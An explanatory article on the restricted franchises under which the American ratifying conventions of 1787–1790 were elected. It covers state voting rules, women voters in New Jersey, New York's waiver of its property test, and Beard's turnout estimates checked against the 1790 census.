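# Who counted as the ratifying people under restricted founding-era franchises

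## Ratification, and the different groups called "the people"

Ratification is the approval that turns a proposed constitution into law. The thirteen original states ratified the Constitution of the United States between December 1787 and May 1790, each through a convention that voters elected solely to accept or reject it. The text opens with "We the People of the United States", but most of the adults who would live under it had no part in choosing the conventions. As Mark Stein points out in *Originalism and Original Exclusions* (2010), the franchise, or legal right to vote, excluded nearly all women, enslaved people, almost all Native Americans and many poor white men. Lawyers and philosophers still disagree about how much authority such approval can give a constitution.

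### How the 1787 proposal became law

By 1787 Americans had written many constitutions but had seldom voted on one. The historian John Kaminski (2025), in the Heritage Foundation's *The Ratification Clause*, counts more than a dozen state constitutions from the revolutionary years, nearly all of which were declared in force by the bodies that wrote them, without a popular vote. In 1780, Massachusetts instead had its town meetings vote on a draft, and a convention added up the towns' votes. New Hampshire did much the same a few years later. Akhil Reed Amar (2005), in *In the Beginning*, the first chapter of his *America's Constitution*, counts six attempts in those two states to win popular approval for a constitution, only two of which succeeded.

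The thirteen states had meanwhile joined under the Articles of Confederation, which their legislatures took three and a half years to approve. Amending the Articles required the agreement of Congress and of every state legislature, so a single state could block any change, and no amendment ever succeeded. In May 1787 a convention met in Philadelphia to revise the Articles, with delegates from every state except Rhode Island. The delegates wrote a new constitution instead. They had no power to enact it, so they had to decide whose approval would put it into effect.

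Roger Sherman of Connecticut wanted to keep to the procedure in the Articles of Confederation. James Madison of Virginia replied that the new constitution needed adoption "by the supreme authority of the people themselves". Kaminski lists the practical reasons that led other delegates to the same conclusion. State legislators would be slow to approve a document that cut their own powers, and they had sworn oaths to the existing state governments. Most legislatures also had two chambers to win over, while a convention had only one. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts distrusted the idea of appealing to the people because he thought the people of New England had "the wildest ideas of Government in the world". In July the delegates voted for conventions, nine states to one.

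The delegates took longer to agree on how many states must ratify, with proposals for seven, eight, nine, ten and all thirteen. Nine had the advantage of being familiar, since the Articles already required nine states to declare war, borrow money or make treaties. *Population and Constitution-Making, 1774–1792*, from the Center for the Study of the American Constitution (CSAC) at the University of Wisconsin, describes a further concern that seven small states might ratify and still hold less than half the country's population, while nine seemed sure to hold more than half. That calculation counted each state's whole population, though only its voters would choose the convention.

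Daniel Carroll of Maryland and Rufus King of Massachusetts had insisted that all thirteen states ratify. Otherwise, they said, the Constitution would "operate on the whole though ratified by a part only". To meet this objection, King proposed the next day that the Constitution take effect only among the states that adopted it. Article VII, in the House of Representatives' official text, accordingly makes ratification by nine conventions enough to establish the Constitution "between the States so ratifying the Same".

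The Philadelphia convention's resolution of 17 September 1787 asked for conventions of delegates "chosen in each State by the People thereof". The Confederation Congress repeated the phrase eleven days later when it sent the draft Constitution to the state legislatures, which were to call the elections. Congress did not endorse the draft, but its resolution began "Resolved unanimously", and George Washington wrote to Madison that the "apparent unanimity will have its effect".

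The state dates below follow CSAC's list of the convention votes.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 September 1787 | The Philadelphia convention signs the draft |
| 28 September 1787 | Congress sends it to the state legislatures |
| December 1787 | Delaware (7th), Pennsylvania (12th), New Jersey (18th) and Georgia (31st) ratify |
| January–May 1788 | Connecticut (9 January), Massachusetts (6 February), Maryland (26 April) and South Carolina (23 May) ratify |
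| 21 June 1788 | New Hampshire ratifies, the ninth state to do so |
| 25 June and 26 July 1788 | Virginia and New York ratify |
| 2 August 1788 | North Carolina's first convention ends without ratifying |
| First Wednesday of March 1789 | The new government begins |
| 21 November 1789 | North Carolina's second convention ratifies |
| 29 May 1790 | Rhode Island ratifies |

Some lists of ratification dates differ by a day or two. According to the Georgia Archives, for instance, Georgia's convention voted on 31 December and signed its act of ratification on 2 January. The *United States Senate Manual* gives the later date.

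Washington therefore took office as president of eleven states. North Carolina and Rhode Island stayed outside until they ratified, so King's remedy worked for states, but individuals had no such choice. Once a state's convention had ratified, the Constitution bound the delegates who had voted no, the people who had elected them, and everyone in the state who had never had a vote.

### What Wilson and Madison claimed for popular approval

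Opponents of the Constitution complained that the Philadelphia delegates had overstepped their instructions, which were only to revise the Articles. James Wilson, a lawyer and one of those delegates, answered them at the Pennsylvania ratifying convention on 4 December 1787. He argued that making a proposal is not an exercise of power. The draft had no more validity than a text "flowing from a private pen", and only the citizens could give it force: "By their FIAT, it will become of value and authority". He contrasted this with Pennsylvania's own constitution, whose framers, he said, had tried to "rivet" it on the people before they could vote for an assembly under it.

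Six weeks later Madison made the same case in *The Federalist 40*, one of the newspaper essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay published under a shared pen name to win support for ratification. He wrote that the draft was "of no more consequence than the paper on which it is written" unless those to whom it was addressed approved it. He admitted that the delegates had departed from their commission in one respect, because they were supposed to report a plan for every legislature to confirm and had instead reported one for the people of nine states to confirm. But the people's approval, he argued, would "blot out all antecedent errors and irregularities".

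On this account, popular approval gives the text its authority and cures any defects in how it came about. It can do neither unless those who approve are "the people" or can act for them. If an assembly of landowners approved a constitution on its own behalf, the constitution would have only the authority of landowners.

Neither Wilson nor Madison defined "the people". Wilson spoke of "the citizens of the United States" and Madison of "the people themselves", but the delegates cast the legally binding votes. Elsewhere in the essay, Madison complains that a majority in one small state, with a sixtieth of "the people of America", had once defeated a measure that the other twelve states supported. The fraction reads most naturally as a share of inhabitants, most of whom could not vote.

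Madison also had a fallback argument. Even if the delegates had broken their instructions, he wrote, Americans should ask less who was giving the advice than "whether the advice be good". On this view, a constitution might deserve support because of its contents. But he did not abandon his first argument. In an 1821 letter, which Stein quotes, he still described the state conventions as the place where the Constitution received "all the authority which it possesses".

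### Five groups in one community

When Delaware became the first state to ratify, its delegates called themselves "Deputies of the People" and wrote in their form of ratification that they acted "for and in behalf of ourselves and our Constituents". Those constituents might be the men who had voted for the delegates, everyone who could have voted, or every inhabitant of Delaware. A hypothetical community shows how much the choice matters.

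Suppose 1,000 people live in a community that holds a vote on a constitution. All 1,000 are the governed, because the constitution will bind them whether or not they can vote. Two hundred of them are enslaved, and the community does not recognise them as members. The other 800, including women and children, are its members. Half of the inhabitants are adults: 100 enslaved people, 200 free women and 200 free men.

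The law gives the vote only to men with a freehold, meaning land owned outright or held for life. This was the usual property test in eighteenth-century America. It was not quite a test of wealth, since a prosperous farmer who rented his fields from year to year had no freehold. In the invented community, 140 of the 200 free men pass the test. They are the ratifying electorate, the people legally entitled to vote on the constitution or for the delegates who decide on it. Of these, 56 vote, 34 yes and 22 no.

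| Group | Number | The 34 yes votes as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| The governed | 1,000 | 3.4% |
| Members | 800 | 4.3% |
| Those entitled to vote | 140 | 24% |
| Those who voted | 56 | 61% |
| Those who voted yes | 34 | 100% |

A supporter can correctly report that three voters in five approved, while an opponent can correctly report that fewer than one inhabitant in twenty-five did. The opponent's figure is low partly because it counts children, who would have no vote under any likely rule. Measured against the 500 adults, the yes votes come to about 7 per cent. Estimates for the actual ratification need the same care, including one Stein cites that roughly 2.5 per cent of the population voted in favour.

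The electorate of 140 leaves out 360 of the 500 adults, so it is a partial people, meaning a ratifying electorate that leaves out a large part of the adults who will be governed. Whether such an electorate looks broad or narrow depends on the comparison. Amar calls the American ratification the most democratic deed the world had seen, and notes that several states relaxed their usual property rules for it. Stein stresses that only a small minority of adults could take part. Both can be right, because Amar compares the voters of 1787 with earlier electorates and Stein compares them with everyone who might have voted.

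The 200 free women are members without a vote, and many of them would have been subject to coverture, the legal rule that placed a married woman's property and legal acts under her husband's control. The English jurist William Blackstone gave the best-known statement of the rule in the 1760s, writing that husband and wife "are one person in law". His version narrowed the rights wives had held in practice, according to the National Constitution Center, and American lawyers copied it into their treatises, from which it passed into state law. Blackstone maintained that most of these restrictions were for the wife's protection and benefit, in a passage that the New-York Historical Society reproduces. Where a husband controlled his wife's land, a property test such as the freehold test could exclude her even if no rule mentioned her sex. But coverture lasted only as long as the marriage, so it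 cannot explain the exclusion of widows and single women.

Real cases are less tidy than the table. In 1787 and 1788, Americans voted for delegates, not on the Constitution itself, so the yes voters are hard to count. New York's voters, for example, elected a convention with a large majority opposed to the Constitution, but it ratified anyway. It is also unclear exactly whom the Constitution governed. Native Americans had some degree of self-rule, as Stein notes, so it is not obvious how far the Constitution governed them. And any constitution that lasts will soon govern people who were not alive to vote on it.

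### Legal, sociological and moral legitimacy

People who call a constitution legitimate may mean different things. The constitutional scholar Richard Fallon distinguished three of these meanings in *Legitimacy and the Constitution* (2005), and his terms have become useful well beyond the American case.

Legal legitimacy means validity under legal criteria. The ratification of 1787–1790 had a weak claim to it under the law then in force, because the Articles of Confederation required every state legislature to agree and Article VII did not. The young John Quincy Adams called the procedure "an open and bare-faced violation" of solemn engagements. Fallon accepts that its legality is questionable but thinks this matters little now, because the Constitution's legal standing depends more on present acceptance. He draws on the philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that law rests on the practice of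 judges and other officials who treat certain rules as binding. In the same way, Parliament's statutes stopped being law in the thirteen colonies when people there stopped accepting them.

A regime has sociological legitimacy to the extent that people believe it deserves respect, whether or not they are right. Fallon (2020), in *Author's Response*, gives the example of the Nazi regime, which may have had a good deal of sociological legitimacy in 1930s Germany but had no moral legitimacy.

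A constitution is morally legitimate if it deserves to be respected and obeyed, even by people who dislike what it requires. Fallon does not require perfect justice, which no constitution has ever achieved. He judges the American Constitution to be "minimally" rather than "ideally" legitimate, in part because it has never had unanimous consent. He counts democratic decision, just results and fair procedures as sources of moral legitimacy, which leaves room for Madison's fallback argument about good advice.

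The dispute over restricted franchises is mainly about moral legitimacy, since nobody doubts that American courts treat the Constitution as law. Stein uses Fallon's terms to criticize originalism, the view that courts should enforce the meaning a constitutional provision had when it was adopted. He argues that, because of who could not vote, ratification alone cannot give the provisions adopted before the Civil War enough moral legitimacy to override a statute passed today. This argument is narrower than saying that the Constitution has no claim to obedience, and it is compatible with Fallon's "minimally" legitimate constitution. It remains open whether the votes of 140 men could give the other 360 adults any duty to obey.

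## Who could vote for the American ratifying conventions, 1787–1790

No national law set the franchise for the ratifying conventions. Congress had asked for delegates chosen by the people of each state, and the thirteen state legislatures decided who could vote. Most seem to have let in the people who could already vote for the lower house of the state legislature. The electorate therefore depended on state rules that differed considerably and were in some cases decades old. New York dropped its property test for this election, and New Jersey's ordinary rules did not exclude women.

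### The ordinary rules

*State Voting Qualifications, 1776-1855* reproduces tables of state voting requirements compiled by the historian Alexander Keyssar. The summary below gives the requirements he lists for electing the lower house. "None" means he lists no such requirement. Voters also had to be adults, and no state gave enslaved people the vote. A freehold "worth 40 shillings a year" was land that could bring in £2 a year in rent.

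| State | Property or tax test | Residence | Sex or race named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Freehold worth 40 shillings a year, or £40 of personal property | None | None |
| Delaware | Freehold of 50 acres, or £40 of property clear of debt | 2 years in state | None |
| Georgia | £10 of property and liability for tax, or a mechanic's trade | 6 months in state | White men |
| Maryland | Freehold of 50 acres, or £30 of property | 1 year in county for those without the 50 acres | Freemen |
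| Massachusetts | Freehold worth £3 a year, or £60 of any property | 1 year in town | Men |
| New Hampshire | Payment of the poll tax | None | Men |
| New Jersey | £50 of property clear of debt | 1 year in county | None |
| New York | Freehold worth £20, or a tenancy worth 40 shillings a year; payment of state taxes | 6 months in county | Men |
| North Carolina | Payment of public taxes | 1 year in county | Freemen |
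| Pennsylvania | Payment of public taxes, or being a freeholder's son | 1 year in state | Freemen |
| Rhode Island | Freehold worth £40, or 40 shillings a year, or being a freeholder's eldest son | None | None |
| South Carolina | Freehold of 50 acres or a town lot, or a small tax payment | 2 years in state | White men |
| Virginia | Freehold of 50 acres, or a town lot with a house | None | White men |

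Keyssar dates South Carolina's bar on Black voters to 1778 in one table and to 1790 in another. The state adopted constitutions in both years, and the state's residence and tax figures may come from the later one. The 1778 constitution already limited the vote to free white men, so the bar was in force when the state elected its convention in 1788.

### How the tests worked in practice

A 24-year-old man who worked on his father's land and owned almost nothing himself could not vote in Virginia. He could vote in Pennsylvania, which admitted freeholders' sons, and in New Hampshire if he paid the poll tax, a charge on each man regardless of what he owned. In Rhode Island he could vote only if he was the eldest son.

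A shopkeeper with £70 of stock, no debts and a rented shop would have met the property requirement in Massachusetts, Connecticut and New Jersey, but not in Virginia, where goods did not count. If he had bought the stock on credit, he would also have failed in New Jersey, which counted only property clear of debt. A tenant farmer could vote for the New York Assembly if his tenancy was worth 40 shillings a year and he had paid his taxes.

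Local officials also had some discretion in applying the test. Jensen (1978), in *The Documentary History of the Ratification of the Constitution*, describes how a Connecticut man became a "freeman", the status he needed to vote for the legislature. He applied to the selectmen, the elected officers of his town, and a justice of the peace had to approve. Besides meeting the property requirement, he had to be "of a quiet and peaceable behavior, and civil conversation".

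Delaware required voters to take an oath of allegiance to the new state, which excluded men who had refused to swear it. This political test does not appear in Keyssar's tables. In November 1787 the lower house proposed to waive the oath for the convention election, so that everyone with the ordinary qualifications of "residence, age, and property" could vote. The upper house removed the waiver, and the lower house accepted the change.

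The oath may have made little difference in Sussex County, where Whigs, the party that claimed the Revolution as its own, faced opponents whom they called Tories. Whig petitioners complained that men who had refused the oath voted anyway. A pamphleteer on the same side put the number at 40 to 50 in just two of the county's ten districts. Both accounts come from the losing party, but the more serious complaint has better support. Thomas Rodney, a member of the legislature who heard the testimony, wrote that 260 to 300 armed Tories had assembled about a mile from the polls. They left their weapons in the field and went in small groups to vote. A few Whigs came to the polling place, and none of them voted. The legislature upheld the result, so legally qualified men had stayed away from an election that counted as valid. (The quarrel was local, as both parties favored the Constitution.)

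Distance also affected who could vote. New Jersey's election law let sheriffs in eight counties move the polls from place to place. A clerk's diary from Morris County records five days of voting, first at the courthouse, then at Troy and Rockaway, and then at the courthouse again. Moving the polls gave a man without a horse a much better chance of voting than he had in the five counties with a single polling place. Voters in eight of the state's thirteen counties also voted aloud, so a landlord or creditor could hear how a man voted.

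### Why estimates of the excluded differ

Historians have no register of voters that shows what share of white men these rules excluded. They have to estimate it by comparing the legal test with tax lists, deeds and wills, and the result depends heavily on the choices they make.

In a hypothetical county with a rule like Connecticut's, 60 of 100 adult white men own enough land to qualify, and another ten have no land but enough livestock or goods. Ten more are sons living on their fathers' farms, and the remaining 20 are laborers and poor tenants. A historian using only land records would conclude that the test excluded 40 per cent of the men. Counting personal property as well lowers the figure to 30 per cent. If the source is a list of household heads, it omits the ten sons, and the test seems to exclude 20 men out of 90, or 22 per cent.

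These calculations differ because they use different definitions of property and include different people in the comparison, not because any of them contains an arithmetic mistake. Many of the sons would later inherit land and qualify, so an estimate of how many men could vote in 1788 will be lower than an estimate of how many could vote at some point in their lives. The 1788 number is the relevant one for who ratified the Constitution, since a man who inherited his farm in 1795 could not yet vote when the conventions were elected.

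The records also have gaps. A tax list may show a man's property but not his debts, which matters wherever the law required property clear of debt. Lax officials may have let unqualified men vote, as the Sussex petitioners alleged. And a figure from one state is a poor guide to another, since New Hampshire required a tax payment while Virginia required 50 acres.

### Free Black voters

According to Keyssar, only Virginia, Georgia and South Carolina had laws barring free Black men from voting at the time of ratification. In the other ten states, a free Black man who met the property or tax requirement and the residence requirement had the same legal right to vote as a white man.

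Later voting laws support this reading. Delaware adopted a racial bar in 1792, Maryland in 1801, New Jersey in 1807, Connecticut in 1818, North Carolina in 1835 and Pennsylvania in 1838. In 1821 New York ended its property requirement for white men but kept one for Black men. These states would have had less reason to write such rules if their earlier rules had already excluded Black voters. In 1857 Justice Benjamin Curtis relied on the early Black voters in his dissent from the Supreme Court's *Dred Scott* decision.

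Most Black Americans were enslaved, so only a minority had the legal right to vote. Among free men, the property tests were hardest to meet for those who had recently left slavery with nothing. A procedure like Connecticut's, in which town officers judged an applicant's conduct, could also have excluded Black men without any racial rule. There is little direct evidence of Black men voting. The Museum of the American Revolution has identified at least four free Black men on a New Jersey poll list, but that list is from a group dating to around 1800, more than a decade after the state ratified. The number of Black men who voted for convention delegates is unknown.

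### Women in New Jersey

New Jersey's constitution of 1776 gave the vote to "all inhabitants" who were worth £50 and had lived in their county for a year, and it referred to voters as "they". When the legislature called the ratifying convention in October 1787, it kept the same electorate, inviting "such of the inhabitants of this state as are entitled to vote" for the Assembly. A widow or single woman with £50 clear of debt therefore had a legal right to vote for delegates. Coverture would have kept most married women from qualifying.

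It is much less certain that any woman used this right in 1787. The evidence is a poll list from Burlington Township with two women's names on it, known only from a transcript in a historical journal of 1920. Boston 1775's *When Women Lost the Vote in New Jersey, and Other Troublesome History* relays a *New York Times* account that researchers could not find the original. Some scholars suspected a copying error because "Iona" might be a misreading of "Jona", a common abbreviation of Jonathan. New Jersey also elected its legislature every year, so even an accurate transcript would settle the question only if the list came from the convention election.

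The evidence that women voted in New Jersey is far better for later years. Researchers from the Museum of the American Revolution checked names on surviving poll lists against other records and have found 163 women on nine lists from 1800 to 1807, including 46 on an 1801 list from Montgomery Township. The lists show that women voted in more than token numbers.

But New Jersey's legislature wrote "he or she" into its election laws only in 1790 and 1797, after the state had ratified. By the early 1800s, according to Boston 1775, each party was accusing the other of courting women's votes too eagerly. In 1787 the law was less explicit, and Jensen found no evidence of rivalry in the state's election of convention delegates, so candidates had little reason to bring new voters to the polls. The later lists make it plausible that a few women voted for delegates, but they don't show that any did.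 New Jersey ended women's voting in 1807 with a law that confined the vote to white men.

Keyssar's tables show that Connecticut, Delaware and Rhode Island did not specify that voters had to be men either, but no comparable evidence of women voting has turned up there. According to Boston 1775, two widows may have voted at a town meeting in Sudbury, Massachusetts, in 1655. The next documented case of American women voting in a government election comes from New Jersey after the Revolution.

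### New York drops its property test

For ordinary elections in New York, Article VII of *The Constitution of New York* (1777) required a man voting for the Assembly to have a £20 freehold or a tenancy worth 40 shillings a year, to have paid state taxes, and to have lived in the county for six months. It made an exception for certain freemen of Albany and New York City. Voters for the state Senate needed a £100 freehold.

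On 31 January 1788 the Assembly set these tests aside for the convention. Its resolution, reprinted in Teaching American History's *New York Calls for a Ratification Convention*, opened the vote to "all free male citizens of the age of twenty-one years, and upwards" and allowed any of them to be a delegate. It contained no property, tax or racial requirement and did not mention the six months' residence. But it left matters it had not covered to the ordinary election law, so the residence requirement may have survived.

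It is unclear why the legislature did this. The Assembly's recorded votes were on other questions. It voted 27 to 25 against a preamble criticizing the Philadelphia delegates for writing a new constitution instead of revising the Articles, and 28 to 23 against adding that the convention was to meet for "free investigation, discussion and decision". Teaching American History's *New York Calls for a State Ratifying Convention* records that the Senate agreed to the resolution by 11 votes to 8, after attempts to delay it had failed. An anonymous contributor to a message-board thread, *Who voted for the specially elected state conventions to ratify the constitution?*, suspects that the Constitution's opponents expected poorer men to vote against it, but admits having no proof.

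The effect is easier to see because New Yorkers elected their Assembly and their convention at the same polls in the same week. Kaminski, Saladino and colleagues (2005) compare the results in *The Documentary History of the Ratification of the Constitution*. In New York City's Out Ward, 78 people voted for a state senator, 137 for assemblymen and 533 for convention delegates. Elsewhere, the best comparison is between the votes that men who stood for both bodies received in each race. In Columbia County, two candidates each received 364 more votes for the convention than for the Assembly, an increase of about 24 per cent. Henry Wisner of Orange County received 240 votes for the Assembly and 332 for the convention. In Ulster County, three candidates received between 50 and 141 per cent more votes for the convention.

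Kaminski and colleagues warn against attributing the whole increase to the wider franchise. The three Ulster men faced the same electorates, yet one of them gained nearly three times as much as another, so something besides the rules affected the results. Some qualified voters may have cared about the Constitution and not about the Assembly. Still, a qualified man already at the polls could vote for assemblymen with little extra trouble, so many of the almost 400 people in the Out Ward who voted for delegates but not for assemblymen probably had no right to vote for assemblymen.

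The figures count only men who voted, so they do not show what share of New York's men the ordinary test excluded. The waiver let poor men vote, including free Black men if officials accepted them as citizens, but even in New York women and enslaved people remained excluded.

### Amar's eight states

According to Akhil Amar's *In the Beginning*, eight states elected delegates under special rules "more populist and less property-focused than normal". Amar adds that two more had standing rules that let nearly all taxpaying men vote, and that no state made its rules stricter.

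Amar's count of eight states covers both who could vote for delegates and who could serve as one. Many states set a higher property requirement for legislators than for voters. Amar notes that no state held convention delegates to the higher standard it set for its upper house, and that most did not hold them even to the lower-house standard. Relaxing the requirement for delegates would put a state among his eight even if no additional person could vote.

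A later article by Amar, excerpted in History News Network's *The Year That Changed Everything*, does not distinguish the qualifications for voting from those for serving as a delegate. Just after saying that ordinary people took part "with both voices and votes", he writes that in eight states "the usual property qualifications were lowered or eliminated", and he gives New York as his example. Most readers will conclude that eight states let poorer men vote. In a more careful version, quoted in the message-board thread, the essay collection *Myth America* says the qualifications were relaxed for voting, for serving as a delegate, "or both".

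The same anonymous contributor looked through the legislatures' resolutions and concluded that only New York had waived a property test for voters. On this reading, every other state applied its rules for electing the lower house to the election of convention delegates. This claim can be partly checked against the resolutions of five states, which are printed in the *Documentary History*.

| State | Who could vote for delegates | Who could be a delegate |
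|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Those qualified to vote for the General Assembly | "Suitable persons" |
| New Jersey | Those entitled to vote for the Assembly | "Suitable persons" |
| Georgia | The same voters as for representatives | Officeholders became eligible |
| Connecticut | Those qualified to vote in town meetings | No special requirement |
| New York | All free male citizens aged 21 or over | The same |

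Delaware, New Jersey and Georgia kept their existing qualifications for voters, but Delaware and Georgia changed the rules for delegates. In Delaware, the lower house's draft required delegates to meet the qualifications for a seat in that house. The upper house replaced this with a request for "suitable persons", and the final resolutions contained no property requirement for delegates. Georgia's constitution barred a man from holding two offices, and the legislature lifted the ban for the convention. Jensen thinks it did so to ensure a quorum and to let the state's leading men take part.

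Connecticut complicates the anonymous reading. Freemen's meetings normally elected the lower house there, but the legislature gave the choice of delegates to town meetings. The land requirement for voting in a town meeting was higher, at 50 shillings a year instead of 40, with £40 of personal property as the alternative. But freemen could vote in town meetings even if they fell short of the higher figure. The change therefore excluded no freemen, and it admitted men who had enough property but had never gone through the procedure for becoming freemen. Jensen found no explanation for the change, though he points out that town meetings could adjourn and meet again to debate instructions for their delegates. The electorate grew slightly, by an unknown number of propertied men.

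The broad reading of Amar's article, that eight states relaxed the property test for voters, is very hard to defend. Three of the thirteen states did not relax it, and Amar counts two others separately because their standing rules were already broad. All eight remaining states would therefore have had to lower their tests, including Virginia, which had one of the strictest, and Connecticut, which kept a property test throughout. The anonymous contributor saw no sign of this in the resolutions, though an unsigned post without quotations is weak evidence about the states outside the table.

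The claim in his book is more plausible. When a legislature dropped the property test for delegates, voters could send a poorer man to the convention, or one whose wealth was not in land, but this did not change who could vote. Among the five states in the table, only New York dropped its property test for voters.

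## How many people voted, and how their votes were weighted

Far fewer men voted for delegates to the ratifying conventions than were eligible. In Boston, about 2,700 men could vote, and 760 did. Nobody added up a national total at the time, and the surviving returns cover only some towns and counties. The historian Charles Beard extrapolated from these returns in *An Economic Interpretation of the Constitution of the United States* (1913) to reach the best-known national estimate, 160,000 voters.

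### An estimate of 160,000 voters

Beard's book argued mainly that people who held money, government debt, factories and ships had pushed the Constitution through because they stood to gain from it. Its chapter on the popular vote opens with James Wilson's description of ratification as the act of "a whole people". Beard wanted to know how many of the people had approved the Constitution.

An earlier historian, Jameson, had estimated that the property test excluded about a fifth of adult men in Massachusetts, and Beard thought that no state excluded more than a third. He believed that indifference and long journeys to the polls kept many more men away. He then collected what figures he could find for the elections of delegates. The table gives the main ones, with a fuller total for New York County.

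| Place | Votes | Compared with | Share | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 760 | 2,700 men with the vote | 28% | Reported turnout |
| Philadelphia | 1,450 | 28,000 inhabitants | 5% | Sum of two candidates' votes |
| Baltimore | 1,347 | 13,000 inhabitants | 10% | Sum of two candidates' votes |
| New York County | 2,836 | 33,131 inhabitants | 9% | Reported turnout |
| Pennsylvania | 13,000 | 70,000 men with the vote | 19% | Opponents' estimate |
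| Maryland | 6,000 | 25,000 men with the vote | 24% | An opponent's estimate |

For Philadelphia and Baltimore, the totals add the votes of the leading candidate on each side. This could miscount the voters, because each man voted for several delegates and could choose some from each side. The method can be checked in New York County. John Jay led the Federalists, who supported the Constitution, with 2,735 votes, and Governor George Clinton led the Antifederalists, who opposed it, with 134, for a sum of 2,869. A newspaper report reproduced in Tufts University's *New York 1788 Constitutional Convention, New York County* put the whole number of votes at 2,836. If both figures are right, at least 33 men voted for both Jay and Clinton, and adding the leaders' votes overstates turnout there by only about 1 per cent.

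The two statewide totals come from opponents of the Constitution, who had reason to make the vote look small. Beard accepted the Pennsylvania figure because he doubted that the opponents who reported it would greatly exaggerate something others could check.

He also drew on elections that did not choose delegates. In Massachusetts, about 2 per cent of the population voted for governor in most years of the early 1780s. The share rose above 5 per cent in the spring of 1787, after Shays' Rebellion, an uprising of indebted farmers, and stayed near 5 per cent during the debate over the Constitution. In four districts or states that held early federal elections, between 2.7 and 3.6 per cent of the free or white population voted.

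From this evidence, Beard estimated that no more than 5 per cent of the population had voted for convention delegates. Turnout was higher in some towns, but only about 3 per cent of Americans lived in towns of more than 8,000 people, and he thought turnout was lower in the country. He wrote of "the population in general" but applied the 5 per cent to the 3.2 million free inhabitants, which gives 160,000 voters.

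### From 160,000 voters to 100,000 supporters

To estimate how many of these voters favored the Constitution, Beard first grouped six states: New Hampshire, Massachusetts, New York, Virginia, Rhode Island and North Carolina. The last two at first refused to ratify, and in the other four the newly elected conventions were either against ratifying or too evenly divided to call. The six states had about 1.9 million free inhabitants, and he assigned 900,000 of them to the opposition. Five per cent of 900,000 is 45,000 voters.

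He added 6,000 opponents in Pennsylvania, which made 51,000, and allowed for an unspecified number in Maryland, South Carolina and Connecticut. He treated the remaining states as unanimous. He concluded that "not more than 100,000 men" had favored the Constitution, so his allowance for the three states must have been at least 9,000.

Beard admitted that his figures were "rough guesses" and that a majority of the voters might well have been against the Constitution. His method gives some support to that suspicion, because he credited the opposition with only 47 per cent in the six states, even though North Carolina's first convention had voted 184 to 84 against ratifying and Rhode Island's voters had rejected the Constitution by eleven to one.

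The assumption of equal turnout everywhere is also doubtful. The book prints the highest vote on each side for seven New York counties. These votes total about 20,700, or nearly 8 per cent of those counties' inhabitants. New York had dropped its property test for the election, so its turnout is a poor guide to Virginia's. Still, a single national percentage hides differences of this size.

Beard's figure of 100,000 is the number of voters he assigned to the Federalist side. These were not "yes" votes in the ordinary sense because, as he pointed out, some men trusted their delegates to decide, others voted without knowing much about the question, and some places had no contest.

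Robert Brown and Forrest McDonald published book-length attacks on Beard's work in the 1950s. *An Economic Interpretation of Rhode Island's 1788 Referendum on the Constitution* (Herndon and Murray 2019) summarizes the dispute. Brown accused Beard of using "questionable figures in a manner open to criticism" and argued that more men owned land and could vote than Beard's book implied. If Brown was right, a larger share of the men who didn't vote stayed away by choice rather than because the law excluded them. That would matter a good deal for judging the electorate, but it would not change how many men voted. Beard himself had blamed apathy more than the property tests.

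McDonald collected information about the property of delegates to the Philadelphia and state conventions and concluded that their votes did not follow the economic division the book described. In 1984 the economists Robert McGuire and Robert Ohsfeldt partly revived the theory with a statistical analysis of the delegates' votes. This debate is about why delegates voted as they did, so it does not change the estimate of turnout.

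### The estimates against the 1790 census

The first national census, begun in 1790, counted about 3.9 million people, including about 700,000 who were enslaved and about 807,000 white males aged 16 and over. It did not separately count those who had reached 21, the usual voting age, so the number of adult white men is an estimate. If a fifth of the 807,000 were between 16 and 20, about 650,000 were 21 or older.

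| Compared with | 160,000 voters | 100,000 in favor |
|---|---|---|
| All inhabitants, 3.9 million (count) | 4.1% | 2.6% |
| Free inhabitants, 3.2 million (count) | 5% | 3.1% |
| White males 16 and over, 807,000 (count) | 20% | 12% |
| White men 21 and over, 650,000 (estimate) | 25% | 15% |

The percentages are less exact than they look, because both numerators are guesses. Comparing them with all adults also requires assuming how many inhabitants were adults. If two in five were, there were about 1.6 million adults, including women and enslaved people. Roughly one adult in ten then voted, and one in sixteen voted for the Federalist side.

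The 1790 census does not quite match the electorate in place or time. It included about 85,000 people in Vermont, which took no part in these elections because it had not yet joined the Union. Kentucky and Tennessee do belong in the comparison, because in 1788 they were still part of Virginia and North Carolina, and their voters sent delegates to those states' conventions. According to CSAC, North Carolina ceded Tennessee to the United States in 1790, and Kentucky became a state in June 1792. The population was also growing by about 3 per cent a year, so it was smaller in 1788 than in 1790. Correcting for Vermont and for two years' growth raises the turnout figure from 4.1 to about 4.4 per cent of the population, a change much smaller than the uncertainty about the 160,000.

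The local figures allow another rough check on Beard's estimate of 160,000 voters. If between two thirds and four fifths of adult white men could vote, the national electorate was between 430,000 and 520,000. In Boston, Pennsylvania and Maryland, between 19 and 28 per cent of eligible men voted. At those rates, the national total would be roughly 80,000 to 145,000. Beard suspected that his estimate was too high, but it would have been too low if a few more states had matched New York's turnout.

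Larry Simon, in a 1985 law review article that Stein cites, estimated that "roughly 2.5%" of the population voted in favor of ratification. Simon collected several sources for the figure, but it almost exactly matches 100,000 voters as a share of the whole census population, so it may not be independent confirmation. It is compatible with Beard's much higher "one in six of the adult males" because Simon's percentage includes women, children and enslaved people in the denominator.

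### Rhode Island's referendum

In one state, Rhode Island, the voters decided on the Constitution itself. The legislature refused to call a convention and ordered a popular vote in every town on 24 March 1788. The town clerks recorded each man's name and vote. The modern count from the town records is 238 for the Constitution and 2,714 against, or 8 per cent in favor. The official state record gives 237 and 2,708, apparently because of copying errors.

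Many Rhode Island Federalists boycotted the referendum. They said the Constitution had to go to a convention, and complained that "town bosses" controlled the towns. Providence, a center of Federalist support, recorded only one vote, which was against the Constitution. Newport recorded one vote for and ten against. John Kaminski has argued that the boycott was meant to hide the Federalists' weakness, since full support from both towns would still have left them with fewer than half as many votes as their opponents. He also suggests that some Antifederalists in the two towns stayed away for fear of social or economic retaliation. The referendum is good evidence that most Rhode Island voters opposed the Constitution, but the eleven-to-one margin overstates the opposition.

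Herndon and Murray put turnout at 27.4 per cent of eligible voters. That figure matches the simple average of the thirty towns' percentages, in which tiny Jamestown counts as much as Newport. Weighting each town by its number of voters gives about 25 per cent for the state, and about 30 per cent for the 28 towns outside Newport and Providence, the towns where the boycott had least effect. These percentages all depend on an estimate of the number of eligible voters.

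### Which Rhode Islanders voted yes

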